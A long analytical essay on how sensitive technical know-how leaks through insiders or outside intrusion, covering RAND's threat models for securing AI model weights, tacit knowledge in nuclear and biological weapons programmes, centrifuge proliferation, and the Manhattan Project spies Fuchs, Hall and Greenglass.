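# Insiders and outsiders in the spread of sensitive technical know-how

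## Who counts as an insider, and what can leak

Sensitive technical know-how is everything a group needs to make a guarded technology work, from drawings and computer files to practised skill. Governments and companies have tried to keep such know-how to themselves in nuclear weapons, jet engines, advanced chips and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), but have often failed. When a rival obtains a secret technology, the obvious question is whether a trusted person or a stranger took it.

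Defenders need to distinguish insiders from outsiders because the two call for different protection. Fences, passwords and software patches keep out people who have no business inside, but do little about an engineer with a valid pass. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, a handbook for teachers of nuclear security, point out that such a person bypasses layers of security that an outsider would have to defeat, and that insiders had a part in every openly reported theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. That record leaves out thefts that nobody noticed or reported. One of their cases is Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute. In 1992 he took home about 1.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium in some 25 to 30 small thefts, keeping the total below the loss that the institute's accounts allowed for. Nobody at the institute noticed. The police found the uranium by accident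 when they arrested him along with neighbours whom they suspected of stealing batteries.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) put insiders and well-funded criminal hackers in the same class of attacker because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. They add that the specific measures overlap only partly, so a defender who has paid for one defence still has to pay for much of the other.

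### Access and initiative

Insiders are usually defined by their authorised access. *Insider Threat Mitigation* quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force, which defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources", including people and buildings as well as information and networks. Similarly, "insider" below means anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or secrets, whoever pays them. This includes contractors, as well as the vendors, custodians and repair staff given as examples on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's page *Insider Threat*.

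Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge authorisation by whether a person was allowed to take or transfer the material, regardless of their credentials, so someone with legitimate access can still steal it. A researcher who may read a design but sends it to a rival acts "without authorization", even if they used a valid badge to reach it.

Insiders become involved in different ways. A volunteer insider decides unprompted to take secrets or pass them on. A recruited insider acts for an outside party that approached, paid, pressed or placed them. A placed insider is someone an intelligence service has trained to get a job at the target. An unwitting insider doesn't know that someone else is exploiting their access or what they say. For example, a friendly stranger at a conference dinner may steer an ordinary conversation towards what the stranger's employer wants to know, a technique intelligence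 officers call elicitation.

In the external route, people acquire know-how without authorised access or the knowing help of an insider. The word "knowing" matters here, as the case of the stolen password below will show.

Arguments about spies and hackers often fail to separate who had access from who took the initiative. People with access and people without it can both act on their own initiative or for somebody else, although "insider" suggests a traitor with their own plan and "outsider" suggests a foreign service giving orders. The examples in the table are invented.

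| | Acted unprompted | Acted for another party |
|---|---|---|
| **Had authorised access** | Volunteer insider: an engineer at a turbine maker posts blade drawings, unasked, to a foreign embassy. | Recruited insider: a rival firm offers the engineer money for the drawings, and the engineer accepts. |
| **Had no authorised access** | External route: a hacker breaks into the turbine maker's network out of curiosity, then looks for a buyer. | External route: an intelligence service orders its hackers to fetch the drawings. |

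Figures on known cases suggest that insiders who work with outsiders are not always recruited by them. In the cases behind Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), 238 insiders (21.3%) colluded with outsiders, while outsiders had recruited or induced only 157 (14.0%). Even if all 157 went on to collude, at least 81 others colluded without having been recruited or induced. The share of volunteers seems to be higher among spies. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat*, a training sheet for US defence staff, cites a report on known American spies in which 70% had volunteered.

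An insider can also begin as a volunteer and later be recruited. Rodney Wilkinson worked at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station in the early 1980s, while it was under construction. Hobbs and Moran relate that he stole the site plans, with encouragement from his girlfriend but no request from anyone else, and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), the movement fighting apartheid. The ANC checked the plans, vetted him, and then asked him to sabotage the station. He hesitated but agreed, and planted four mines there in December 1982. Since Wilkinson volunteered the plans but was recruited for the sabotage, it seems best to apply these labels to acts rather than people.

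Some operations belong in both rows of the table. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) allows for external adversaries, insiders, or "both together in collusion", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real campaign to chain several methods of attack. Below, "combined operation" means one that uses an insider together with outside intrusion or resources. The outside party must help obtain the secret, for example by supplying malicious software for the insider to plant or specialists who explain which files are worth taking. Paying the insider and collecting the material is not enough, because nearly every operation with a recruited insider would then count as combined.

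### Hard cases

Definitions based on access are hard to apply. In *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams describe a study of 23 high-value heists conducted by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The most common inside helper was someone the robbers had coerced. Under the definitions above, that person is a recruited insider, however unwilling. The study ended with a call for a clear rule on when an outsider becomes an insider. Such a rule is hard to write because several kinds of people are difficult to classify.

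An insider is anyone given access by the people who control it, even if that access was never properly authorised. A. Q. Khan, who later used Dutch centrifuge designs to help Pakistan build nuclear weapons, worked as a subcontractor's translator at an enrichment plant in the Netherlands in 1974. According to Hobbs and Moran, his clearance covered only restricted work, and his employer ignored the approval procedure for entering the site. He had no authorised access on paper, but he was an insider because the people who controlled entry let him in. If the test were correct paperwork, the most careless organisations would appear to have the fewest insiders.

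By the same reasoning, David Dale was an insider, even though he acted outside his permitted hours. He was a temporary contractor who worked day shifts at a General Electric nuclear plant in Wilmington. One night in January 1979, he got past the gate by showing a Florida driving licence, which had the same blue background as a permanent employee's badge. He then opened the laboratory with his own key card and took two cans of low-enriched uranium.

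A visiting scientist is harder to classify. CISA's list mentions people whose badge identifies them as having regular or continuous access, which a guest escorted for one afternoon lacks. The wider definition used below counts the guest as an insider during the visit, because the hosts have let the guest onto the premises and chosen what to show them. The case of Elyesa Bazna, valet to a British ambassador during the Second World War, shows why access to premises should count. He leaked thousands of classified documents to Nazi intelligence. Presumably nobody had authorised him to read them, but he was allowed to be in the house.

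Official definitions treat former employees differently. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA 2015), a US industry association, includes anyone who "has, or once had, authorized access". CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* refers to "authorized access or understanding of an organization", and a person who resigns keeps the understanding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate danger, partly because people who leave may not realise that what they know is secret. The simplest rule is to classify a leak by when the person obtained the information. Anything they learned or copied while employed counts as taken by an insider, but anything they obtain by logging in six months after leaving, with a password that nobody cancelled, counts as taken by the external route.

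An employee who types a password into a false login page is an unwitting insider, but the theft that follows counts as external because nobody inside knowingly helped. CISA includes complacent and unintentional acts among insider threats, so a tally built on its definition could count the same theft as an insider case. The narrower rule is preferable in practice because screening staff for disloyalty would never have found this employee, whereas a better login system might have stopped the attack. The RAND report's catalogue of attacks makes a similar distinction, listing this sort of trickery under compromised credentials, apart from bribery and extortion.

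The hardest case to classify is a customer with early access to an unreleased product, who has permission to use the system but not to see how it works. One workable answer is to treat the customer as an insider for any confidential material the supplier hands over, and as an outsider for whatever the customer works out by studying the product's behaviour, since later buyers could do the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "observability" for how far outsiders can infer a technique from a system's behaviour. In practice, an investigator may find it very hard to tell whether a customer learned a technique from confidential material or from studying the product.

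CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports new material on remote work, visitor screening and departing staff. One security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* would go further and count AI agents as insiders.

Defining insiders by access is useful because investigators can usually verify access, unlike motive. But it puts people as different as a cleaner and a chief designer in the same category. A more serious problem is that it makes figures harder to compare. The rule classifies deceived employees under the external route, while many official definitions count them as insiders, so two organisations could report very different insider shares from identical events.

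### Threat models and compartments

No defence can stop every attacker, so security planners begin with a threat model, which specifies the attackers a defence should stop and the means those attackers have. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced a threat model with five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. OC1 is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. OC5 is an operation on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a leading state. Five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describe a system that would probably stop attackers of the same number, though at SL5 the wording weakens to "could plausibly be claimed to".

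Insiders are classed at OC3, alongside professional gangs. A disgruntled researcher has far less than $1 million to spend, but already has substantial access, which the gangs are assumed to lack at the start. SL3 does not protect against all insiders, because a state at OC4 or OC5 can bribe an employee or plant one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat planted operatives as a problem for the higher levels, where they admit that detection remains difficult.

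Their main answer is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information their work requires. They illustrate it with an imaginary AI company where one team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe depends on the mix of training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. Under a simple need-to-know custom, she asks her manager, and the recipe team sends a summary that answers only her question.

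Stricter versions of the same idea add more controls. At the third level, each team's work has a codeword, and teams exchange summaries through a channel that logs them. The fourth level adds separate encryption keys and requires two people to approve a transfer. At the fifth, the teams work in separate facilities, and Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe.

Compartments help protect against both hackers and insiders. A hacker who takes over Dr Chen's account gets only what she has access to, and so does a foreign service that bribes her. To collect everything, an attacker needs a separate operation against each compartment. But AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which the strictest compartments prevent. The experts RAND consulted agreed that compartments were fundamental to protecting this kind of knowledge, but they disagreed sharply about measures that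 would greatly reduce productivity.

### What can leak

How well any of this works depends on the form the secret takes. It can be a working artifact, which is something that already functions, such as a centrifuge, a chip, or a file of model weights. Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code to run them, make up a trained AI model. The secret can also be a written design, such as drawings, specifications, or source code, from which somebody else could try to build the thing. Or it can be skill held by people, including tacit knowledge, which they have learned by practice and cannot fully write down.

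Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that whoever holds a leading model's weights can run the model at once, without further research. Someone who steals a training method has nothing to run, but the method may improve every model they train from then on, if they have the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

The same secret can exist in several forms. The training recipe in the example might be code on a server, a document in a shared folder and knowledge in the heads of the people who developed it. Each form can be stolen in a different way, so securing the code doesn't stop a developer from describing the recipe over dinner. A short idea can leak without any file being copied. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.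 A pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to pass on that way, but an intruder on the network could copy all of it in a night, along with the documents. The intruder would still lack whatever the team knows how to do but has never written down.

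## Why a stolen design is not yet a working technology

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, studied how much unwritten knowledge matters for nuclear weapons, since much of the written knowledge has long been public. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argued that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, the world would in a qualified sense have forgotten how to make the bomb, whatever remained in the archives.

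Their definition of tacit knowledge, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so it also includes what people could write down but haven't. An insider can still write that part down for a buyer, but if words can't capture the knowledge, the buyer needs the person or years of practice.

Their argument has four steps:

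1. Making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics, drawings and computer programs.
2. Anyone can copy a drawing without meeting its author, but tacit knowledge passes between people who work side by side.
3. A team that has only the documents must recreate the skill by trial and error. There is no reason in principle to expect this to be easier than creating it the first time.
4. Skills decay when nobody practises them. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, people who wanted the weapon back would have to reinvent it.

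Both authors concede that such forgetting would be incomplete. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, and engineers in civilian nuclear power would preserve some of the relevant skills. The idea has nevertheless stayed in use. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in its account of what would make disarmament hard to reverse.

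### What the designers said

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories between 1989 and 1991 for the study, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Most came from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. The interviews covered only unclassified information about how designers work, not the features of particular weapons.

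Designers still needed personal skill, even though by then they were using computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, based on well-established physics. The interviewees described every program as an approximation. One said that the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the test explosion came within 25 percent of the predicted energy.

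Weapon designers relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and for how ageing, temperature or the quirks of a factory would affect a weapon. One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

Newcomers acquired judgement through something close to an apprenticeship, working with senior designers who reviewed their simulations and their readings of experiments. The interviewees estimated that a recruit with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. The factories also relied on the designers, and those at Livermore handled some 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to say whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

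The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, which provides limited evidence of what happens when practice stops. Some senior staff left, and interviewees recalled that those who stayed grew more confident in their calculations. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. But three years is much shorter than two generations, and the episode may reflect the lack of experiments more than a loss of skill.

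These witnesses had reasons to exaggerate. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs are at risk tend to describe their skills as irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the laboratory members who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. A harder objection to answer is that most interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, while older and bulkier designs were more forgiving. Their testimony therefore provides little evidence about how hard it is to build a first, simple bomb.

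### Teams that already had a design

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the first atomic bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but most of the unexpected work was engineering that the physicists had taken for granted.

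People in later programmes knew the technology could be built, and some had far more to go on. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology.

| Programme | Start to first test | What the team had from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 to 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 to 1949 | A detailed description of the American bomb, but nobody who had worked on it |
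| Britain | 1947 to 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955 to 1960 | Physicists who had helped to produce bomb material in wartime, but no weapon designers |
| China | about 1955 to 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and shredded papers that two Soviet designers left behind |

None of them was as fast as the Americans, who had nobody to copy. The British result is the most surprising, because Britain had both documents and people. Its team hoped the manual would spare them most of the work done at Los Alamos. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but their jobs in America had not covered everything, and their knowledge of how to work plutonium was sketchy. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the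 programme employed over 5,000 staff besides its industrial workers, including more than 1,000 on weapons. The team also changed the core of the design twice, so the bomb they tested was no longer a copy.

The table does not measure tacit knowledge, because every country in it also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken by itself. The countries also differed in budget and urgency. In Britain, other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff.

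Livermore did not lack nuclear material, because it could draw on the American stock. When it opened in 1952, few of its staff had designed a weapon, but those with clearance could read what Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. The third, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the first success came only in March 1955. These results do not clearly show that documents are not enough, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, and some of the failures probably happened because its own designs were too ambitious.

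MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked, which counts against their argument. So tacit knowledge can't be an absolute barrier. Large, well-funded teams recreated what they lacked, though it took them years. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the effect to friction. Pakistan's experience seems to fit. According to American officials, China gave the country a proven bomb design, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it.

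### Organisations that could not use what they knew

In nuclear programmes a large state organisation eventually closed the gap between a design and a working technology, but biological weapons programmes have often failed to do so. For her book *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. She found that development was slow and expensive and rarely gave the expected results, however much a government spent. Many officials and security experts had believed that motivation and materials were enough to produce a weapon.

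Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the weakness of weapons programmes to how they organise and manage their people. She sums up the Soviet case in a chapter title as "failed integration". The Soviet Union had the money and the scientists, but a weapons programme also has to join up the work of separate groups. It has to let the people who developed a process teach those who will run it, and keep experienced staff long enough to train their successors, both of which secrecy makes harder.

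Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons, but its biological attacks killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in an earlier article also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that intangible factors, such as organisation, held back small programmes like Aum's and South Africa's just as they held back large ones. She thinks covert programmes suffer more, because hiding restricts the spread of knowledge. A group that fears discovery can't advertise for an experienced technician or ask a university for advice when a step goes wrong.

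Defenders also limit conversation among their own people when they divide a secret into compartments. A thief who has to hide the programme that will use the stolen material must limit it in a similar way, and may have to do so for longer.

*Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* accepts much of the book but doubts its optimism that the barriers will survive progress in biotechnology. The historical cases can't settle this dispute, because they come from a time when laboratories had to do by hand some of the work that machines may do later.

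### What a person can carry and a file cannot

These histories suggest that a secret lost through a person may be worth more to the recipient than the same secret lost through a network. If the recipient's first attempt fails, a copied file may not explain why. Someone who has done the work can look at the failed part, recognise the fault and show a colleague what to change.

Gernot Zippe's career shows how much know-how one person can carry. As a prisoner in the Soviet Union after the Second World War, he worked on gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956. He eventually agreed to go to the University of Virginia and repeat his Soviet work there, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp relate in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. His work led to a new generation of centrifuges in the United States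 and Europe. Nuclear Engineering International reports that some analysts credit German scientists with speeding up the Soviet nuclear effort by perhaps five to ten years, a rough estimate that covers much more than centrifuges.

But insiders have this advantage only when they pass on their skill as well as documents. An engineer who only hands over photographs of drawings gives the recipient roughly what a hacker would have taken, though perhaps better chosen. An engineer who also answers questions afterwards is more valuable, and one who moves to the recipient's laboratory is more valuable still. People can also carry skill abroad without stealing anything, for example when a retired specialist takes a consulting job.

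No single person knows the whole technology either. Even the more than twenty British veterans of Los Alamos had gaps in their knowledge. The recipient also has to be able to learn. Libya, for example, reported that it never got a centrifuge working, even with a European expert's help.

### Kemp's centrifuge programmes

All of this implies that stolen designs are worth less than people fear. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former science adviser to the US State Department, gives a more uncomfortable reason to think so: many countries may not need the designs at all.

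Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He concluded that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Formerly secret studies by the American and British governments supported this conclusion. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he mentioned 21 programmes and interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran.

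Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a figure of 14, but for countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, according to a passage from Kemp in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. He thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. In his account, the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as engineering tools that had been state of the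 art in the 1950s became ordinary.

Skill still matters in this history, but it no longer has to come from another centrifuge programme. A country can find much of it in its own industry, or buy machines that do what craftsmen once did. MacKenzie and Spinardi had considered this possibility and offered Iraq as a counterexample. From the mid-1970s Iraq spent heavily on foreign equipment and collected the relevant literature and software, yet it had no bomb by 1991. They attributed much of this failure to a shortage of skilled people, although Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also closed off one route to a bomb.

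Kemp treats Libya, and possibly Iraq, as exceptions. In his view, their political and bureaucratic institutions were the obstacle, because a state still has to know how to run a research programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biological weapons, but they disagree about how many states have this problem. Kemp expects it to stop only a small subset of future candidates.

Kemp's evidence is weaker for the claim that many developing countries could now develop centrifuges independently. The countries that have done so include Italy and Sweden, which were already industrialised, and the claim about developing countries is partly an inference from the general growth of their industries. North Korea may be a supporting case, since MIT News reports that Kemp found signs that it had got round import restrictions and could build centrifuges and related equipment. More importantly,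 a centrifuge makes material for a bomb, and most of the countries he studied never built a bomb. His findings therefore don't contradict what MacKenzie and Spinardi say about designing the weapon itself.

If Kemp is right about centrifuges, stopping leaks, whether by employees or intruders, delays a determined state less than security planners tend to assume. As Jenkins reads Kemp, controls still force a country to develop the machine itself and work through the faults, and they can keep it from building high-performance models. It is hard to say how much time a leak saves. Iran obtained centrifuge blueprints in about 1987, and its programme spent the years up to 1997 trying to get a centrifuge working.

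### Which technologies fit which account

Kemp's account fits technologies that have changed little while ordinary industry caught up with them, most clearly the basic centrifuge. MacKenzie and Spinardi's account fits modern warheads much better, and probably the most efficient centrifuges too, since small errors matter more and fewer people have the experience to correct them. It also fits the biological programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied, at least until new tools take over more of the work.

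It is less clear how much practical experience a crude nuclear bomb would require. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could make one using readily available equipment and knowledge. He later signed a more cautious assessment that stressed the need for people with practical experience in several fields. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi knew, no such group had tried.

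The recipient's own skill may matter as much as the type of technology. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters most for a country's first weapon and less afterwards. If that holds more widely, a stolen design is of little use to a beginner but very useful to a rival who already makes something similar and lacks one idea.

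## Volunteers inside the wartime atomic bomb project

In 1945 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but it had good nuclear physicists and was well placed to use a stolen design. It had received secrets from people inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic weapons. Most of these people approached Soviet intelligence themselves, out of political conviction, according to the US Department of Energy history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995).

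The project is therefore probably the best test of what volunteer insiders can do, but it is an imperfect one. Soviet officers directed the volunteers after they offered their help, and David Greenglass, one of the best-known spies, did not volunteer.

### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist Party member, fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. In 1941 he joined Britain's atomic bomb project. Late that year, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, he went to another exiled German communist and offered the Russians information about the work, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, a case history by MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The National Archives in London date the offer to 1942, but their catalogue also describes him as a volunteer.

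Fuchs passed documents to Soviet contacts in England until 1943, when he went to the United States with a team of British scientists. He later moved to the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos and worked on the plutonium bomb. Carr and McGehee (2021), two historians at the laboratory, write in *The fourth atomic spy* that he knew as much about the weapon as anyone.

Fuchs's courier in America was Harry Gold, an industrial chemist. In June 1945, Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. That September, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, he told Gold how fast the Americans were producing material for more bombs. He returned to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the country's atomic research establishment, and kept spying until 1949.

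Fuchs later said that the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb, but he eventually accepted money from them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study posted on an online forum, reports his explanation that he had heard Soviet officers used payments to bind their spies to them, and took the money to prove his loyalty. Nobody can check that now, but he had begun spying well before he was paid.

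Theodore Hall was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. The project hired him at 18, while he was a student at Harvard, and he arrived in January 1944 to work on experiments for the plutonium bomb. That October he went to New York on leave, where he and his former roommate, Saville Sax, each sought out and found a Soviet agent, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. The agents were sceptical until Hall showed them convincing information about the project. He then passed on details of the bomb's design, with Sax as his courier. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also cites a decoded Soviet telegram of May 1945 that credits him with information on separating uranium. OSTI rates Hall's material as less detailed than Fuchs's, but important because it confirmed and supplemented what Fuchs provided.

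Hall's motive is harder to establish. In old age he said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly of the bomb. In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, is suspicious of this explanation because it is easier to give after fifty years, and he thinks ego may have played a large part. But the forum study quotes a former KGB officer's notes from the agency's archives, in which Hall gives much the same reason. He wanted the Soviet Union to be safe from blackmail at a peace conference that was still in the future, which suggests he said this during the war. The notes are only a copy of somebody else's record, but they make it less likely that he invented the reason later.

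Greenglass was an Army machinist who worked briefly at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant in the summer of 1944 before the Army transferred him to Los Alamos. *Release of grand jury transcript points again to frameup of the Rosenbergs* (Mazelis, 2015) recounts his testimony that his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, had recruited him. Rosenberg, an engineer, never worked on the project, but he ran a network of like-minded engineers who spied on American industry. Greenglass's wife, Ruth, carried his information to Rosenberg, who gave it to Soviet intelligence. Greenglass also supplied a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism.

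Greenglass later explained that he had been "young, stupid, and immature" but "a good Communist". So he shared the volunteers' politics, although he waited to be asked. After he left the Army in 1946, Soviet intelligence urged him to study at the University of Chicago as a way back into atomic research and offered to pay his tuition, but the university turned him down.

The full number of spies is still uncertain. In 2019 historians identified a fourth one at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who had worked on the bomb's firing circuits. In the summer of 1944 a volunteer walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret project documents and hurried away. Soviet officers wanted to recruit this person but never found out who it was.

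### Why nobody stopped them

The project's security staff listened to telephone calls and read mail, but Wellerstein points out that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. They nonetheless believed they had succeeded. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out.

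That belief had some basis, because security officers did stop several other attempts. In February 1943 they learned that Soviet agents were trying to contact physicists at the University of California, Berkeley. The officers put the physicists under surveillance and arranged for the Army to draft some of them so it could post them away from sensitive work. In 1944 the project dismissed a Berkeley scientist for passing information, along with several employees of its Chicago laboratory whom the FBI suspected.

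Many of the foiled attempts began with a Soviet approach, which may help explain why the volunteers did better. A foreign agent who tries to recruit scientists has to contact several people, any of whom may report it, and the agent may already be under surveillance. Fuchs made his offer in another country through someone he knew from communist circles, and Hall made his while visiting his family. Rosenberg's approach to Greenglass was nearly as hard to notice because it went through relatives.

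Vetting also failed to expose Fuchs. He had British security clearance for atomic work from 1941 (Bennett 2020, *What's The Context?*). The Americans accepted this clearance without checking it when he arrived with the British team, because a new investigation would have meant questioning a close ally's judgement. An investigation might not have helped much. After Fuchs moved to Harwell, MI5 reviewed his record, including pre-war allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating.

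The project also needed people with scarce skills. Many physicists had belonged to the American Communist Party before the war, and most party members never spied. Excluding everyone with Communist sympathies would have removed a good deal of talent from a programme whose leaders believed they were racing Germany. This is a central part of the forum study's explanation, and OSTI's account of the physicists' politics supports it.

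The FBI and Army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared the job of finding spies. According to Klehr and Haynes in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, both identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a Soviet source and watched the officer who controlled him. Hiskey still got away with spying. The project's head, General Leslie Groves, also feared that Congress would discover the enormous budget and cut it off. After the war he told a congressional hearing that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty.

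Most of the project relied on compartmentalisation, but Los Alamos relaxed it for scientists because Oppenheimer thought they would solve problems faster if they could discuss the whole design. Technicians such as Seborer still saw only part of it. The scientists' freedom to talk probably helped Hall, a junior physicist, more than it helped Fuchs. Fuchs played a major role in developing the plutonium bomb, so he would have seen most of what he gave away even under a strict need-to-know rule.

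OSTI concludes that the project could hardly have prevented such penetration, given the size of the Soviet network and the number of sympathisers. That may be too forgiving, since the FBI and the Army, for instance, could have cooperated better without turning away any physicists.

### How they were found out

American codebreakers eventually exposed the spies. From 1943 the United States and Britain worked to decrypt Soviet telegrams in a project called Venona, and careless Soviet security let them read many. Some described Gold's meetings with a source inside the atomic bomb project. Investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and another German-born physicist, Rudolf Peierls, and by 1949 they had settled on Fuchs.

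This knowledge was not enough to convict Fuchs, because prosecutors could not reveal Venona in court. MI5 intercepted his mail and telephone calls from July 1949 and found nothing incriminating. Its interrogator, William Skardon, then spent months gaining his confidence and repeatedly let him believe he could keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs denied everything in December and confessed in January 1950. According to The National Archives, his conviction rested on the confession alone. The court gave him the maximum sentence of fourteen years.

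That confession led to others. In May 1950 Fuchs recognised Gold in an FBI photograph, according to the Nuclear Museum. Gold confessed and named Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg and his own wife, Ruth. Greenglass received a fifteen-year sentence in return for his cooperation and served almost ten years, while Ruth was never charged. Julius and his wife Ethel, Greenglass's sister, refused to cooperate. The United States executed them in June 1953.

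The case against Ethel was much weaker than the one against her husband. Greenglass said at the trial that Ethel had typed his notes. But he had told the grand jury that he "never spoke to my sister about this at all", according to the National Security Archive's *New Rosenberg Grand Jury Testimony Released!* (2015). Decades later he told a journalist that he had lied to protect his wife (KALW, 2015). OSTI's history, which predates the release of that testimony, says that Ethel knew of Julius's spying and sometimes helped him.

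Hall escaped prosecution even though the codebreakers had identified him in 1949. FBI agents questioned him for three hours in March 1951, and he admitted nothing. According to OSTI, the government did not prosecute him because it would not expose Venona in open court. Wellerstein adds that Hall had used a different courier from Fuchs and Greenglass, so Gold could not testify against him.

The Nation disputes the Venona explanation, partly because the Soviets already knew about the codebreaking from a spy of their own. It argues that Hall owed his freedom to his brother Edward, who was designing missile engines for the US Air Force. The Air Force promoted Edward soon after the FBI interviewed him, and the FBI then dropped the case. This evidence is circumstantial, and the Air Force says it has no file on him. The brother may have mattered, but the simpler explanation seems sufficient: Hall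 did not confess, unlike Fuchs, who went to prison because he did.

Investigators settled on Fuchs too late to protect the design of the plutonium bomb. By then, the Soviet Union had possessed his description of it for about four years.

### What the Soviets did with the material

Spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material. Fuchs and Hall supplied much of the most important information, but sources at other sites provided plans of the Oak Ridge plant and information about a Canadian reactor.

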